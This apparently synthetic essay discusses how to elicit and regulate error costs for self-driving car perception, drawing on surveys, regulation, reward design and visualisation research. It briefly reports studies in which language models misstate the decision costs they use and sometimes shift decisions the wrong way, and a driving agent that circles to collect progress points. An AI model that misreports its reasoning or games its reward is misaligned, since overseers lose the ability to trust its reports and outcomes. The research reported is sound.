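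Averaging people's priorities can also produce a set of priorities that nobody holds. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, had 837 people in the United States choose twenty times between two imaginary programs that predict which job applicants an employer will hire. They estimated each person's priorities from these choices and sorted the participants into five clusters. The two largest, with 377 and 368 people, had opposite priorities. One favoured precision, and the other favoured specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the program correctly identifies. Only the three small clusters, 92 people in all, had strong views about measures of fairness. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could marginalise such minorities.

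The small clusters are the more persuasive part of this evidence. Precision and specificity both improve when a program makes fewer false positive predictions, so twenty choices give little basis for telling them apart. The opposition between the large clusters may also come partly from the statistical method. The sample was unusual too, since almost 95% of the participants had experience developing machine-learning models. Still, a regulator who published only an average would hide such disagreements.

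Nobody asked the German participants whether to average positions, costs or thresholds. Someone who moved a slider to 1,000,000 may have expected her answer to count for ten thousand times as much as an answer of 100. Letting participants vote on the method doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to decide how to count that vote. The responsible body would do better to announce its method before the survey and show how the car would behave under the alternatives. Participants could then at least object before the body decided.

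### Ethics guidelines and binding rules

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, and it published 20 rules in June 2017. As Chan and colleagues note, the commission didn't explicitly mention the problem with the default decision rule, but several of its rules are relevant to how errors should be weighed. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property, as far as the technology allows, if this prevents injury to people. This supports treating overlooking a person as a much more serious error than overlooking a thing.

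Rule 5 requires "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Chan and colleagues object that developers have to balance this risk against usability, because a car that nobody uses can't reduce overall harm, as rule 2 requires.

Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission justifies this exception on the grounds that such programming doesn't single out any individual and reduces the risk to every road user equally. The weights given to different errors meet the first condition, because engineers set them before anyone knows who will be on the road, but they don't always meet the second. A setting that misses fewer pedestrians but causes more sudden stops can make pedestrians safer while endangering people in the car and behind it. Taken literally, the commission's reasoning wouldn't cover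 such a setting even if it prevented many deaths, though the commission can hardly have intended that.

An expert group set up by the European Commission published recommendations in 2020. In Recommendation 8, the group asks policymakers and industry to "enable user choice, seek informed consent options", and to go beyond agreements that customers can only take or leave. Chan and colleagues cite this recommendation in support of surveys like theirs. But it is in the part of the report about data and algorithms and mainly concerns personal data, where the person who consents is usually the one affected. It therefore gives little support for letting an owner decide how much risk a pedestrian faces.

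Recommendation 5, which is more relevant to pedestrians, would let cars behave differently around especially vulnerable road users, to correct inequalities in who gets hurt today. Developers could do this only if the camera system could tell these people apart from others. The group also wants the wider public to help deliberate about these choices.

Neither document is binding, but the German report prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), the act put Germany in the lead worldwide in regulating self-driving cars. It requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and forbids the system to weigh lives by personal characteristics. An owner therefore couldn't lawfully turn a knob to favour the young over the old.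 The act doesn't specify how many needless stops are acceptable for each additional pedestrian detected.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. In June 2025, the government announced that it would implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. A manufacturer could meet this standard for results with many different cost matrices. Some would put more of the remaining risk on pedestrians and less on passengers, so the principles also have to address how cars distribute risk if they are to protect people who never chose a setting.

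## Whether people, including specialists, can state the costs they mean

A regulator choosing between those cost matrices can ask the public or engineers how bad each error is. Either way, the regulator assumes that respondents already have an answer in mind and can report it. But hardly anyone has compared overlooking a pedestrian with stopping needlessly, so many people may first work out an answer when they see the question.

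### Preferences that people make up on the spot

In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of how people answer survey questions about their values. On one view, people already have an opinion on nearly everything and can report it if the question is clear. On the other, they have firm values only on a few basic or familiar matters and work out the rest when somebody asks. Paul Slovic, also a psychologist, argued in 1995 that people often work out their answers this way, and that the method of asking helps shape those answers. Psychologists call such answers constructed preferences.

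The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Many people who choose a good chance of a small prize over a slim chance of a large one still put a higher price on the slim chance. If they had a settled preference between the two bets, they would put the higher price on the one they chose.

Most people probably also construct their error costs when asked for them. Someone can be certain that human life matters far more than a smooth ride without having a number for how much more, but will still give one if a survey requires it.

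People who make up their answers might give different ones on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with decisions about who should get a donated kidney. Online participants chose between two fictional patients who differed in traits such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated in every session. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time when the choice was easy. On the three repeated pairs that divided opinion, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 never changed their answers.

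Close calls seem to explain these inconsistent answers better than carelessness does. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, which suggests they weren't careless. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much each feature mattered to each person, and found that people wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards. Part of this link comes from the method, since the estimates also used the inconsistent answers. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving can pick either without contradicting herself.

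Wavering does more harm when the answer is an error cost. On the German survey's sliders, 100 and 1,000 are neighbouring positions. If a false alarm costs 1, a respondent who hesitates between those two values for a miss is hesitating between thresholds of about 1% and 0.1%.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict every possible choice. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of these choices, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the difference between models of the same person is statistical noise, because 60 answers aren't enough to estimate a model precisely. Even for an imaginary respondent who always followed one fixed rule, the models' predictions matched for only 89% of choices. The disagreement beyond this noise suggests that people's answers to a one-time survey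 depend partly on the day they take it.

### How much is at stake

Even someone with stable values can give a number that misrepresents them if she doesn't know what amounts she is comparing. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. By this definition, "safety is nine times as important as comfort" isn't a trade-off, because it includes no amounts.

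Suppose a manufacturer offers settings that range from 0 to 10 overlooked pedestrians and from 0 to 100 needless stops per 100,000 kilometres. A buyer says that safety is nine times as important as comfort. The software treats this as a ratio between the full ranges, so reducing overlooked pedestrians from 10 to 0 is worth nine times as much as reducing needless stops from 100 to 0. Ten overlooked pedestrians then count as much as 900 needless stops, or 90 stops each.

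A year later the cameras are better, and the settings range only from 0 to 1 overlooked pedestrian. If the buyer repeats her answer, one overlooked pedestrian counts as much as 900 stops, ten times as many as before, even though she still cares about the same things.

Although an error cost compares one miss with one false alarm, it does not avoid this problem, because "a thousand times worse" leaves open what the two errors involve. The miss may be a pedestrian 80 metres away whom the camera mislabels for a tenth of a second, or one whom the car hits. The false alarm may be a touch on the brakes, or an emergency stop in dense traffic. A thousand will seem far too low to a respondent who compares a death with a touch on the brakes, and may seem far too high to one who compares the brief mislabelling with the emergency stop. The German survey did specify its unit, but few people have any sense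 of how bad it is to mistake a car for a bus.

Even answers to precise questions can depend on background amounts, such as how long a decision takes now. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on welfare claims, when the program was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. In an American study, public servants took eight weeks, and the 506 people who answered for themselves accepted an average of 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for each week saved. In a British study, public servants took four weeks, and 739 people accepted 5 points more for each week saved.

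The British gave up about twice as much accuracy as the Americans for each week saved, but a week is a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American one. Both groups therefore gave up about 0.2 points of accuracy for every 1% cut from the wait. In a third study, which described waiting times in percentages, 402 Americans chose between pairs of programs, and the figure was again 0.2. People may therefore have judged what share of the wait they would save rather than how many weeks. The results only suggest this, because the studies also differed in country, type of benefit and range of error rates. For a claimant who can't pay her rent, though, cutting a week from the wait brings the money a week sooner whether the full wait is four weeks or eight.

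Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well people understand each other's preferences. In both countries, current claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, although they could earn money by predicting it correctly. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. These gaps are small, but they are a reason to ask the people most at risk directly instead of asking others to imagine their position.

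### Errors in criminal justice

Criminal justice officials use software to estimate who is likely to offend again. In a survey experiment, 575 Americans chose a cost ratio for such software, that is, how its wrong alarms should weigh against the dangerous people it misses. They preferred ratios that produce more false alarms than misses, but they tolerated fewer false alarms than existing software does. Their choices depended on the severity of the offence, which is a sensible reason to change an error cost. Numeracy, a person's skill with numbers, also made a difference. That is more worrying, because how bad it is to lock up a harmless person doesn't depend on anyone's arithmetic. (Numeracy may also go along with education or political outlook, which could affect what people actually value.)

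One can avoid asking for numbers by showing people the results of two systems and letting them choose. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, did this with 502 online workers and programs that decide which defendants get bail. One of the six comparisons was between these two programs:

| | Correct predictions | Mistaken denials of bail |
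|---|---|---|
| **Equal accuracy** | 61% in both groups | 45% in one group, 24% in the other |
| **Equal false positives** | 79% in one group, 53% in the other | 35% in both groups |

The groups were black and white defendants, and chance determined which group did worse. Participants tended to prefer equal false positives. But a sizeable number of people felt strongly on each side of this and every other comparison, and in most comparisons participants preferred a human judge to either program.

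The preference for equal false positives is harder to interpret. If the two groups are equally large, the program with equal false positives is also more accurate overall, at 66% against 61%, so some participants may have chosen it for its accuracy rather than for equal treatment. Harrison and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Srivastava and others, in which each person made twenty such choices and most participants wanted each group to receive the same share of positive predictions. Harrison's team used a different procedure and reached a different conclusion. This would happen if people form their preferences while answering, but the two experiments also differed in their cases and participants, which might explain the discrepancy instead.

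### Setting an alarm when the costs are known

Someone who knows the error costs exactly may still choose a threshold that doesn't fit them. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students run a simulated production line with an alarm for faulty products. The students knew the error costs and what share of the products was faulty, either 15% or 85%. In some batches a miss cost 120 points and a false alarm 50, and in others the reverse. The students set the alarm's threshold themselves and could adjust it after every ten products. They found out after each product whether they had been right, and a good score earned them money.

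When the two costs changed places, the students moved the threshold in the right direction, but on average only about a quarter as far as they should have. The cost of a miss relative to the cost of a false alarm changed by a factor of 5.8, and they acted as if it had changed by a factor of 1.6.

A third of the students could see, for each threshold they tried, how likely a warning, or the absence of one, was to be right. They lost 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students without this information, and reacted almost perfectly to changes in the share of faulty products. But they reacted no better than the other students to changes in the costs, and a second experiment with 57 students had a similar result. When the researchers asked the students how they had chosen, many said they had looked for a setting with about 95% confidence in one kind of event and about 85% in the other.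 They apparently wanted respectable percentages, which had little to do with what the errors cost.

Mistakes in setting an alarm's threshold sometimes do little harm. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Lehto and others in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose alarm was automatically set to the best threshold.

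These experiments support asking people about costs rather than thresholds, since a computer can convert costs into thresholds without error. But if people see the resulting error rates, they could go back to aiming for respectable percentages and adjust their costs to get them.

### How the controls change the answer

The controls people use to instruct a machine can affect what they ask it to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with 597 Americans. Participants rolled a die ten times, saw the results in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

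The others had a machine report for them and were randomly assigned one of three ways to instruct it. The first group wrote a rule for every number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. The second group picked one of three sets of examples for training the machine, and about half of them picked the honest set. The third group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

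The 15% depends partly on how cheating was defined. The dial had seven positions, and anyone who set it even one position away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the team compared the reported numbers instead. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the groups probably differed little in how much they cared about honesty and money. The difference is that people who write a rule have to spell out the lie, whereas people who set a dial can ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine.

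A slider for setting error costs works much like the dial. A buyer who would never write the rule "don't brake for a person unless you are at least 20% sure" may happily move a slider two notches towards "smooth ride".

Acting through a machine can also make people more considerate. Celso de Melo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance made more cooperative choices than people who acted directly, apparently because they thought less about the short-term gain. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar effect in a game where players can contribute to a common effort against a shared risk. Players cooperated more, and their groups succeeded more often, when artificial agents played for them.

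A choice made in advance may be kinder than one made in traffic, and people may make worse choices with a vague control than with an explicit one. None of these choices is obviously the person's true preference. But an explicit rule is better evidence in one respect, because the person who wrote it knew what she was asking for.

### Leaving the costs to specialists

If ordinary people's answers depend so much on the question, a regulator may prefer to leave the numbers to engineers, who understand how a system uses them. Engineers already choose such numbers when they train driving programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most points. They write a reward function, a formula that adds points for things like progress and subtracts them for things like collisions. Its numbers play the same role as error costs, but they apply to what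 the car does rather than what its camera detects.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on such programs and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total points a car would get for staying parked and for driving halfway to its destination and then crashing. Seven of the nine reward functions give more points for the crash, a ranking that presumably none of the engineers would agree with.

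Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. Let $G$ be the total points for a trip. The break-even share $p$ of successful trips is the one for which

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a successful trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns nothing and a crash loses 900 points. Then $p$ is 0.9, so this reward function favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that allows a crash every 95 kilometres.

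Even the strictest of the nine published functions would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

The same calculation shows that "a thousand times worse" can be a weak penalty. If a successful trip earns one point and a crash loses a thousand, the function allows about one crash every 10,000 kilometres, a distance many people drive in a year.

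The engineers have a partial defence, because a low crash penalty may be a training aid rather than a statement of how bad crashes are. A program that loses a huge number of points for every crash may learn early on never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start with a better driver, or start with a low penalty and raise it gradually to its true value. They also found that at least 13 of the 19 reward functions mixed the goal with hints about how to reach it, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Eight of the ten publications they examined in detail did this without explaining which points were hints and which expressed the goal. The numbers come from research papers rather than cars on sale, and one of them was for a racing game. They are better evidence that specialists don't check such numbers than that specialists have reckless values.

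Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had chosen their numbers by trial and error. They trained a program, watched it drive and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. This can tailor a reward function to one learning method and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere. Serena Booth, Knox and others found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that such tailoring does happen, and that experts tended to judge how good each single step was, although the program maximises the total over all steps. Knox and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that gets points for progress and learns to go round in circles, collecting points repeatedly without ever arriving.

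Knox and colleagues accept changing the numbers after seeing the results if the designer has learned something about what she wants from the car. But few designers seem to think much about this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes reward design as a neglected part of work on autonomous driving.

Engineers don't seem to be much better than anyone else at thinking of the right number. Their advantage is that they can test a number in a few minutes, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car. A regulator could require engineers to run this test, and ask them to run it on numbers from the public too.

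Another approach is to avoid taking anyone's stated costs literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, which a program should interpret in light of the situations she had in mind. In a situation she probably didn't consider, the program acts cautiously instead of trusting her formula. Answers from the public should be treated the same way, because an error cost that someone chose while looking at photographs of city streets is weak evidence of what she would want on a motorway.

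### Models that don't follow the costs they are given

A person may state exactly the cost she means and still not get the behaviour she asked for. A classifier with a cost-based rule applies a cost matrix exactly as given. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no such matrix, so users describe the costs in words.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with medical diagnoses such as diabetes and heart disease. They used four models: two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each case, a model gave the probability of the illness and, separately, a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The team then calculated which error costs best explained the decisions.

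When the team asked the models what costs they used, all four tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with the costs that their decisions implied. For the version of GPT-5 that reasons least, the costs it reported fitted only 24% of its decisions, while the calculated costs fitted 82%. (The calculated costs have a head start, because the team derived them from those same decisions.)

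The team also gave the models specific costs to use. The models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often too little or too much. They shifted in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for the version of GPT-5 that reasons most, in 25% for the one that reasons least, and most often for DeepSeek R1. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better.

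To be safe, a hospital could ask the model only for a probability and have an ordinary program factor in how bad each error would be. It would still need an accurate probability, but nobody would have to guess how the model had interpreted "ten times as bad".

### Telling a mistake from an unusual view

An error cost can be unusual without being mistaken. A passenger with a spinal injury may rate needless stops as much worse than other people do, and she may be right about how they affect her. To show that her number is mistaken, one has to find a conflict between it and something else she believes or wants.

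The clearest conflict is between the number she states and her own ranking of concrete results. Suppose she says that overlooking a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. Over the same distance, setting A overlooks two pedestrians and makes 300 needless stops, while setting B overlooks three and makes 200. By her number, A's errors add up to 2 × 50 + 300 = 400 and B's to 3 × 50 + 200 = 350, so she should prefer B. If she sees both results and chooses A, she is treating overlooking a pedestrian as at least 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

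That doesn't yet prove the 50 is wrong, because she may have made up her ranking on the spot too. She needs to see the conflict and decide which answer to give up. If she sticks with A, 50 was a mistake. If she says she hadn't thought about the extra hundred stops and switches to B, 50 is still her answer, even if her neighbours find it odd. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's rankings, and warns that the measure can mislead designers if the rankings don't reflect what the person believes.

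A number is also wrong if a person chose it because of a false belief about its effect, such as that giving every error the maximum cost makes a car as careful as possible. If her answer changes when researchers only relabel the scale or reorder the questions, at least one of her answers is wrong, unless she was already torn between them, as Boerstler's participants were with two similar patients.

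When Knox and colleagues compare reward functions with drunk teenage drivers, they apply a different standard, which is what society tolerates. A regulator can use that standard to reject a setting and protect other people without claiming that the person who chose it misstated her values. Even if she sincerely accepts a crash every 95 kilometres, the authorities should keep her car off the road.

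None of these tests can detect a consideration that is missing from both the number and the results she compares. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite the observation that people often choose badly because they pursue objectives that wouldn't matter most to them on reflection. A buyer who sees only the total number of overlooked pedestrians can rank the settings with perfect consistency and still change her mind when she learns that most of those pedestrians are children.

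## Survey methods that show people the outcomes

Before someone submits the weight she gives each kind of error, an outcome display shows her how many errors of each kind her weights would lead to, a calculation that participants in the German survey lacked. If the counts come from enough ordinary driving, she also learns roughly how often each error happens. The hard part is finding counts and pictures that people can understand.

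### Counts and pictures

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, described errors as counts over a familiar period. In one example, they asked participants to imagine that they had used their clothes dryer ten times in three months. A home energy monitor had recognised eight of those uses, mistaken two for another appliance, and reported the dryer twice when something else was running. Recall and precision were therefore both 80%, but they used counts because earlier research suggests that people reason better with frequencies than with proportions.

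An icon array shows such counts as a grid of identical figures, some of them coloured. For the people within 46.5 metres of the car in the German study, 22 of 100 figures would be coloured as missed under the passengers' costs, 25 under the outsiders' and 31 under the equal-cost rule. Participants can see at a glance how many people each system detects and how many it misses.

Engineers usually present errors in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true category received each label. For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what makes these tables hard to read. Terms like "false positive" confused people, who also didn't know which way to read the table, how its groups fitted inside each other, or what the numbers referred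 to.

The team then tested several alternatives with 483 people, using the example of a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Some participants got the same table with everyday wording, such as "labeled high risk but did not re-offend", and others got tree diagrams, bar charts or flow charts. Participants did significantly better only with everyday wording. Among the diagrams, flow charts helped people answer the most questions correctly, because they make it obvious which way to read. A survey about cars should therefore start by replacing "false positive" with "the car stopped, but nobody was there".

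### Seeing one error fall as the other rises

Someone who can read a table of errors may still not know how the errors change when the setting changes. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built a display that shows this, again using predictions about defendants. They produced a series of programs, each with a different threshold for predicting a new offence. A user moves a control from one program to the next and sees one kind of error decrease as the other increases.

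Another control trades the total number of errors against the gap in errors between two groups, such as black and white defendants. For this control, Yu and colleagues kept only programs that no other program beat on both measures. These range from a program that makes 1,253 errors with a gap of 158 to one that makes 1,651 errors with a gap of 21.

They randomly assigned participants to a graphical display, a version in words and numbers, or no display, and analysed the answers of 286 people. Everyone answered four questions about basic concepts, such as what a false positive is, and two about trade-offs, such as what happens to false positives when false negatives go down.

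| | Correct answers on basic concepts | Correct answers on trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| **No display** | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| **Graphical display** | 70.9% | 55.8% |
| **Text display** | 74.7% | 65.6% |

The trade-off questions are more relevant here because the German participants needed this kind of understanding. Both displays helped a lot, and plain text did at least as well as graphics. But even with the text display, a third of the answers weren't correct. Participants also seem to have had the display at hand while they answered, so the scores may reflect what they could look up more than what they would remember. Being able to look up the answer is enough for someone who has the same display in front of her when she chooses.

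The three groups gave their own understanding similarly high ratings. A survey team that only asked "Did you understand the trade-off?" would have concluded that the displays made no difference.

### Maps of missed people

Chan and colleagues want to show future participants bird's-eye maps, which, unlike counts, show where the missed people were standing. Each map covers a 60-degree wedge in front of the car, with shaded zones for the braking distances at 30 and 50 km/h. A participant can see whether a setting misses people ten metres away or people at the edge of the braking distance, whom the car may get another chance to detect.

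The maps would need some changes before they went into a survey. Each one combines people from all 500 photographs, so a participant could mistake the dots for a crowd on one street. The maps also leave out everyone whom both settings detect, so participants could not judge what share of people a setting misses. An icon array beside the map would show that share.

A more serious problem is how the researchers represent false alarms. They put pie charts of precision next to the maps and call precision a measure of the car's practical usability. The charts show percentages of pixels, so a participant can't work out from them how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

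Suppose one system draws the outline of every real person slightly too wide, and another draws perfect outlines but sometimes detects a person on an empty road. Both could have a pixel precision of 85%, but only the second would cause needless stops. To measure how often this happens, a team would have to run the network on video and group the pixels into objects, then count the false detections that stay in the car's path long enough for the planning software to brake, and divide by the distance driven. A commuter can relate a figure like "four needless stops per 100 kilometres" to her own trip.

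Without that figure, a display depicts the people the system misses but shows needless braking only as a slice of a pie chart. Most participants would then probably choose more caution than if they could picture both.

### Inferring the costs from comparisons

A survey can also show people outcomes to choose between, instead of asking them to put a number on how bad each error is. A computer then works out which numbers fit their choices. Engineers call this metric elicitation, because it finds the metric, or scoring formula, by which a person judges a system. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019 because people tend to be inaccurate when they state their preferences as absolute numbers. Participants also don't need to foresee consequences, since the survey shows them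 the outcomes.

To find a single ratio, the computer asks a series of questions, each of which halves the remaining range of possible values, measured in powers of ten. Say that a participant thinks overlooking a person is between 1 and 1,000,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The computer describes two systems, one of which overlooks one fewer person than the other but raises 1,000 more false alarms. If she prefers that system, her ratio is above 1,000, and the next question uses a higher number.

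| Extra false alarms for one person fewer overlooked | Worth it? | Her ratio must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 1,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 31,600 | No | 1,000 and 31,600 |
| 5,600 | Yes | 5,600 and 31,600 |
| 13,300 | No | 5,600 and 13,300 |
| 8,700 | Yes | 8,700 and 13,300 |
| 10,700 | No | 8,700 and 10,700 |

The range covered six powers of ten at the start. After six answers it covers

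$$\frac{6}{2^6} \approx 0.094,$$

which is less than a tenth of a power of ten. For comparison, neighbouring positions on the German survey's sliders were a whole power of ten apart.

A full cost matrix is much harder to measure with a survey. With six categories, it has 30 error costs, and because only their ratios matter, 29 have to be estimated. Six questions for each would make 174 questions, far more than most volunteers would answer.

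One way to ask fewer questions is to simplify the matrix. Bhateja and colleagues use a scoring formula that multiplies the share of cases labeled correctly in each true category by a single weight. Six categories then need five ratios, or 30 questions. But participants could no longer say that mistaking a person for a vehicle is less serious than mistaking a person for road, a distinction that the German participants drew very sharply. A compromise would give each category one number for how bad it is to overlook it and another for how bad it is to report it falsely. The seriousness of an error would be the first number for the true category times the second number for the reported category. This would need ten ratios, or 60 questions.

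The computer can also ask fewer questions by skipping pairs of categories that the network hardly ever confuses, since their costs barely affect the result. It can also start from a set of plausible matrices and always pick the question that would rule out about half of those left. Ten such answers are enough to identify the participant's matrix from 1,024 candidates, if it is among them. Dividing the questions among many people works for a regulator who only wants the public's typical costs, but not for a buyer choosing for herself, because most of her matrix would then come from other people's answers.

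Bhateja and colleagues extended the method to cover things that a confusion matrix leaves out, such as price or delay. A car survey could use this to include journey time. In their tests the computer recovered the true weights almost exactly, but it needed 120 comparisons for four weights and 200 for six. Four weights have three ratios to find, and the computer halved the range for each ratio ten times, with four comparisons per halving.

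These tests used a simulated respondent that never contradicted itself, so they show only that the mathematics works. Real people make mistakes, and if a participant gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that all six of her answers are right is only $0.95^6$, or about 74%. A wrong answer to the last question hardly matters, but a wrong answer to the first permanently excludes her true ratio. Repeating the early questions later in the survey would catch many of these mistakes. The last questions will always be difficult, because they ask about results that she finds almost equally good.

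People also have to read two sets of results at once. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), which uses cancer diagnosis as its example, presents them with two charts borrowed from Shen and colleagues, a flow chart to show the direction of the data and a bar chart to show the quantities. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) uses the same charts and adds a way to zoom in. Both papers found that it also helps to print the totals of how many cases are actually positive or negative and how many the program labels each way.

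### Evidence from people who judged outcomes

Kay and colleagues did infer weights from real people's answers, though they used ratings instead of comparisons. Their participants rated how acceptable a system's accuracy was in 16 scenarios with different combinations of precision and recall. The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted the ratings. In the first study, with 50 participants, it was a weighted geometric mean,

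$$P^{\alpha} R^{1-\alpha},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and $\alpha$ is the weight that people put on precision.

One group judged a burglar alarm that recognises strangers. The weight they put on precision, $\alpha$, was 0.42 when the alarm sent its owner a text message and 0.53 when it called the police. This difference can change which alarm scores higher. An alarm that catches every burglar but is wrong half the time it goes off scores 0.75 with the text-message weight and 0.69 with the police weight. An alarm that is never wrong but misses half the burglars scores 0.67 and 0.72. The police weight is uncertain enough that people may have valued precision and recall equally in that case. People evidently responded to what a false alarm would lead to, which is necessary for a survey to measure how bad they consider each kind of error.

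People's judgements of outcomes can differ from the opinions they state directly. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) showed people collisions in which a driver had hit one group of pedestrians to spare another, and asked them to rate the decision from one to five stars. On average, participants rated human and AI drivers' decisions similarly. But when the researchers asked directly whether it was acceptable for human or AI drivers to make ethical decisions, people were more negative about AI.

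Caro-Burnett and Kaneko found a partial explanation by varying the direct question. People mixed their own view with society's unless the question explicitly told them to separate the two. Something similar could happen when a survey asks people to rate how bad each error is. A participant may give the maximum rating to overlooking a person because she thinks a decent person would, and then choose a less cautious car when she compares results. The comparison is probably the better guide to what she wants for herself. Her view of what society should accept may be just as useful to a regulator, so the survey should ask for it separately.

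### Swing weighting

Some people would rather give numbers than answer dozens of comparisons. Swing weighting lets them do so, and it tells them how much each outcome can vary, because ratings of importance mean little without those ranges. Suppose the available settings differ in three respects. Depending on the setting, the vehicle fails to detect 2 to 12 pedestrians and makes 100 to 400 needless stops per 100,000 kilometres, and an average trip takes 30 to 33 minutes. The procedure then goes as follows.

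1. The participant imagines a setting that is worst in all three respects, with 12 overlooked pedestrians, 400 needless stops and 33-minute trips.
2. She may improve one of the three from its worst level to its best. She picks the pedestrians, and this swing gets 100 points.
3. She rates the other swings in comparison. Going from 400 stops to 100 gets 40 points, and saving three minutes gets 10.
4. The computer converts the points. Ten fewer overlooked pedestrians are worth 100 points, or 10 each, and 300 fewer stops are worth 40 points, or about 0.13 each. One overlooked pedestrian therefore counts as much as 75 needless stops.
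5. She sees the number 75 and can change her points if it looks wrong to her.

The computer then finds the setting with the highest total. She doesn't need to know which cost matrix produces that setting, but someone has to measure what each setting does first.

To test whether a participant paid attention to the ranges, a survey team can repeat the exercise with different ones. If the settings now overlook between 2 and 7 pedestrians, the pedestrian swing is half as large as before. It still gets 100 points if she ranks it first, so the 300 stops should get 80 points instead of 40. If she gives them 40 again, she was rating how important safety sounds. The case for using this method to weigh errors rests mostly on this logic, and a trial would have to show whether ordinary participants can follow it. The method also works only for a handful of outcomes, because nobody could rate 30 swings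 carefully.

### Trying a setting out

A participant may have little feeling for a figure like "four needless stops per 100 kilometres", even though it is clear. In a simulated experience, she presses a button repeatedly, seeing one randomly drawn trip each time, until she has a sense of how often things go wrong. This helps with ordinary uncertainty. The decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested the approach in 2011 with seven well-known probability puzzles and an investment task. Even people with no statistical training reached accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes one by one, and many preferred this to a description.

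Simulation works less well for rare disasters. If a car overlooks someone on one trip in 10,000, a participant who simulates 50 trips has a 99.5% chance of never seeing it happen. She would need about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A slightly more dangerous setting would therefore feel as safe as the others, and smoother. Participants should experience the frequent events, such as needless stops, and read how many times the rare ones would happen over a long distance.

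A driving simulator adds the jolt of the brakes and the movement of traffic. Chan and colleagues recommend one for future studies, partly because it may help people put themselves in the situation. It could also let outsiders experience the situation from the pavement. Of these methods, a simulator comes closest to showing people how much an outcome will matter to them, but an hour of phantom braking gives them a poor idea of what a month of it would be like.

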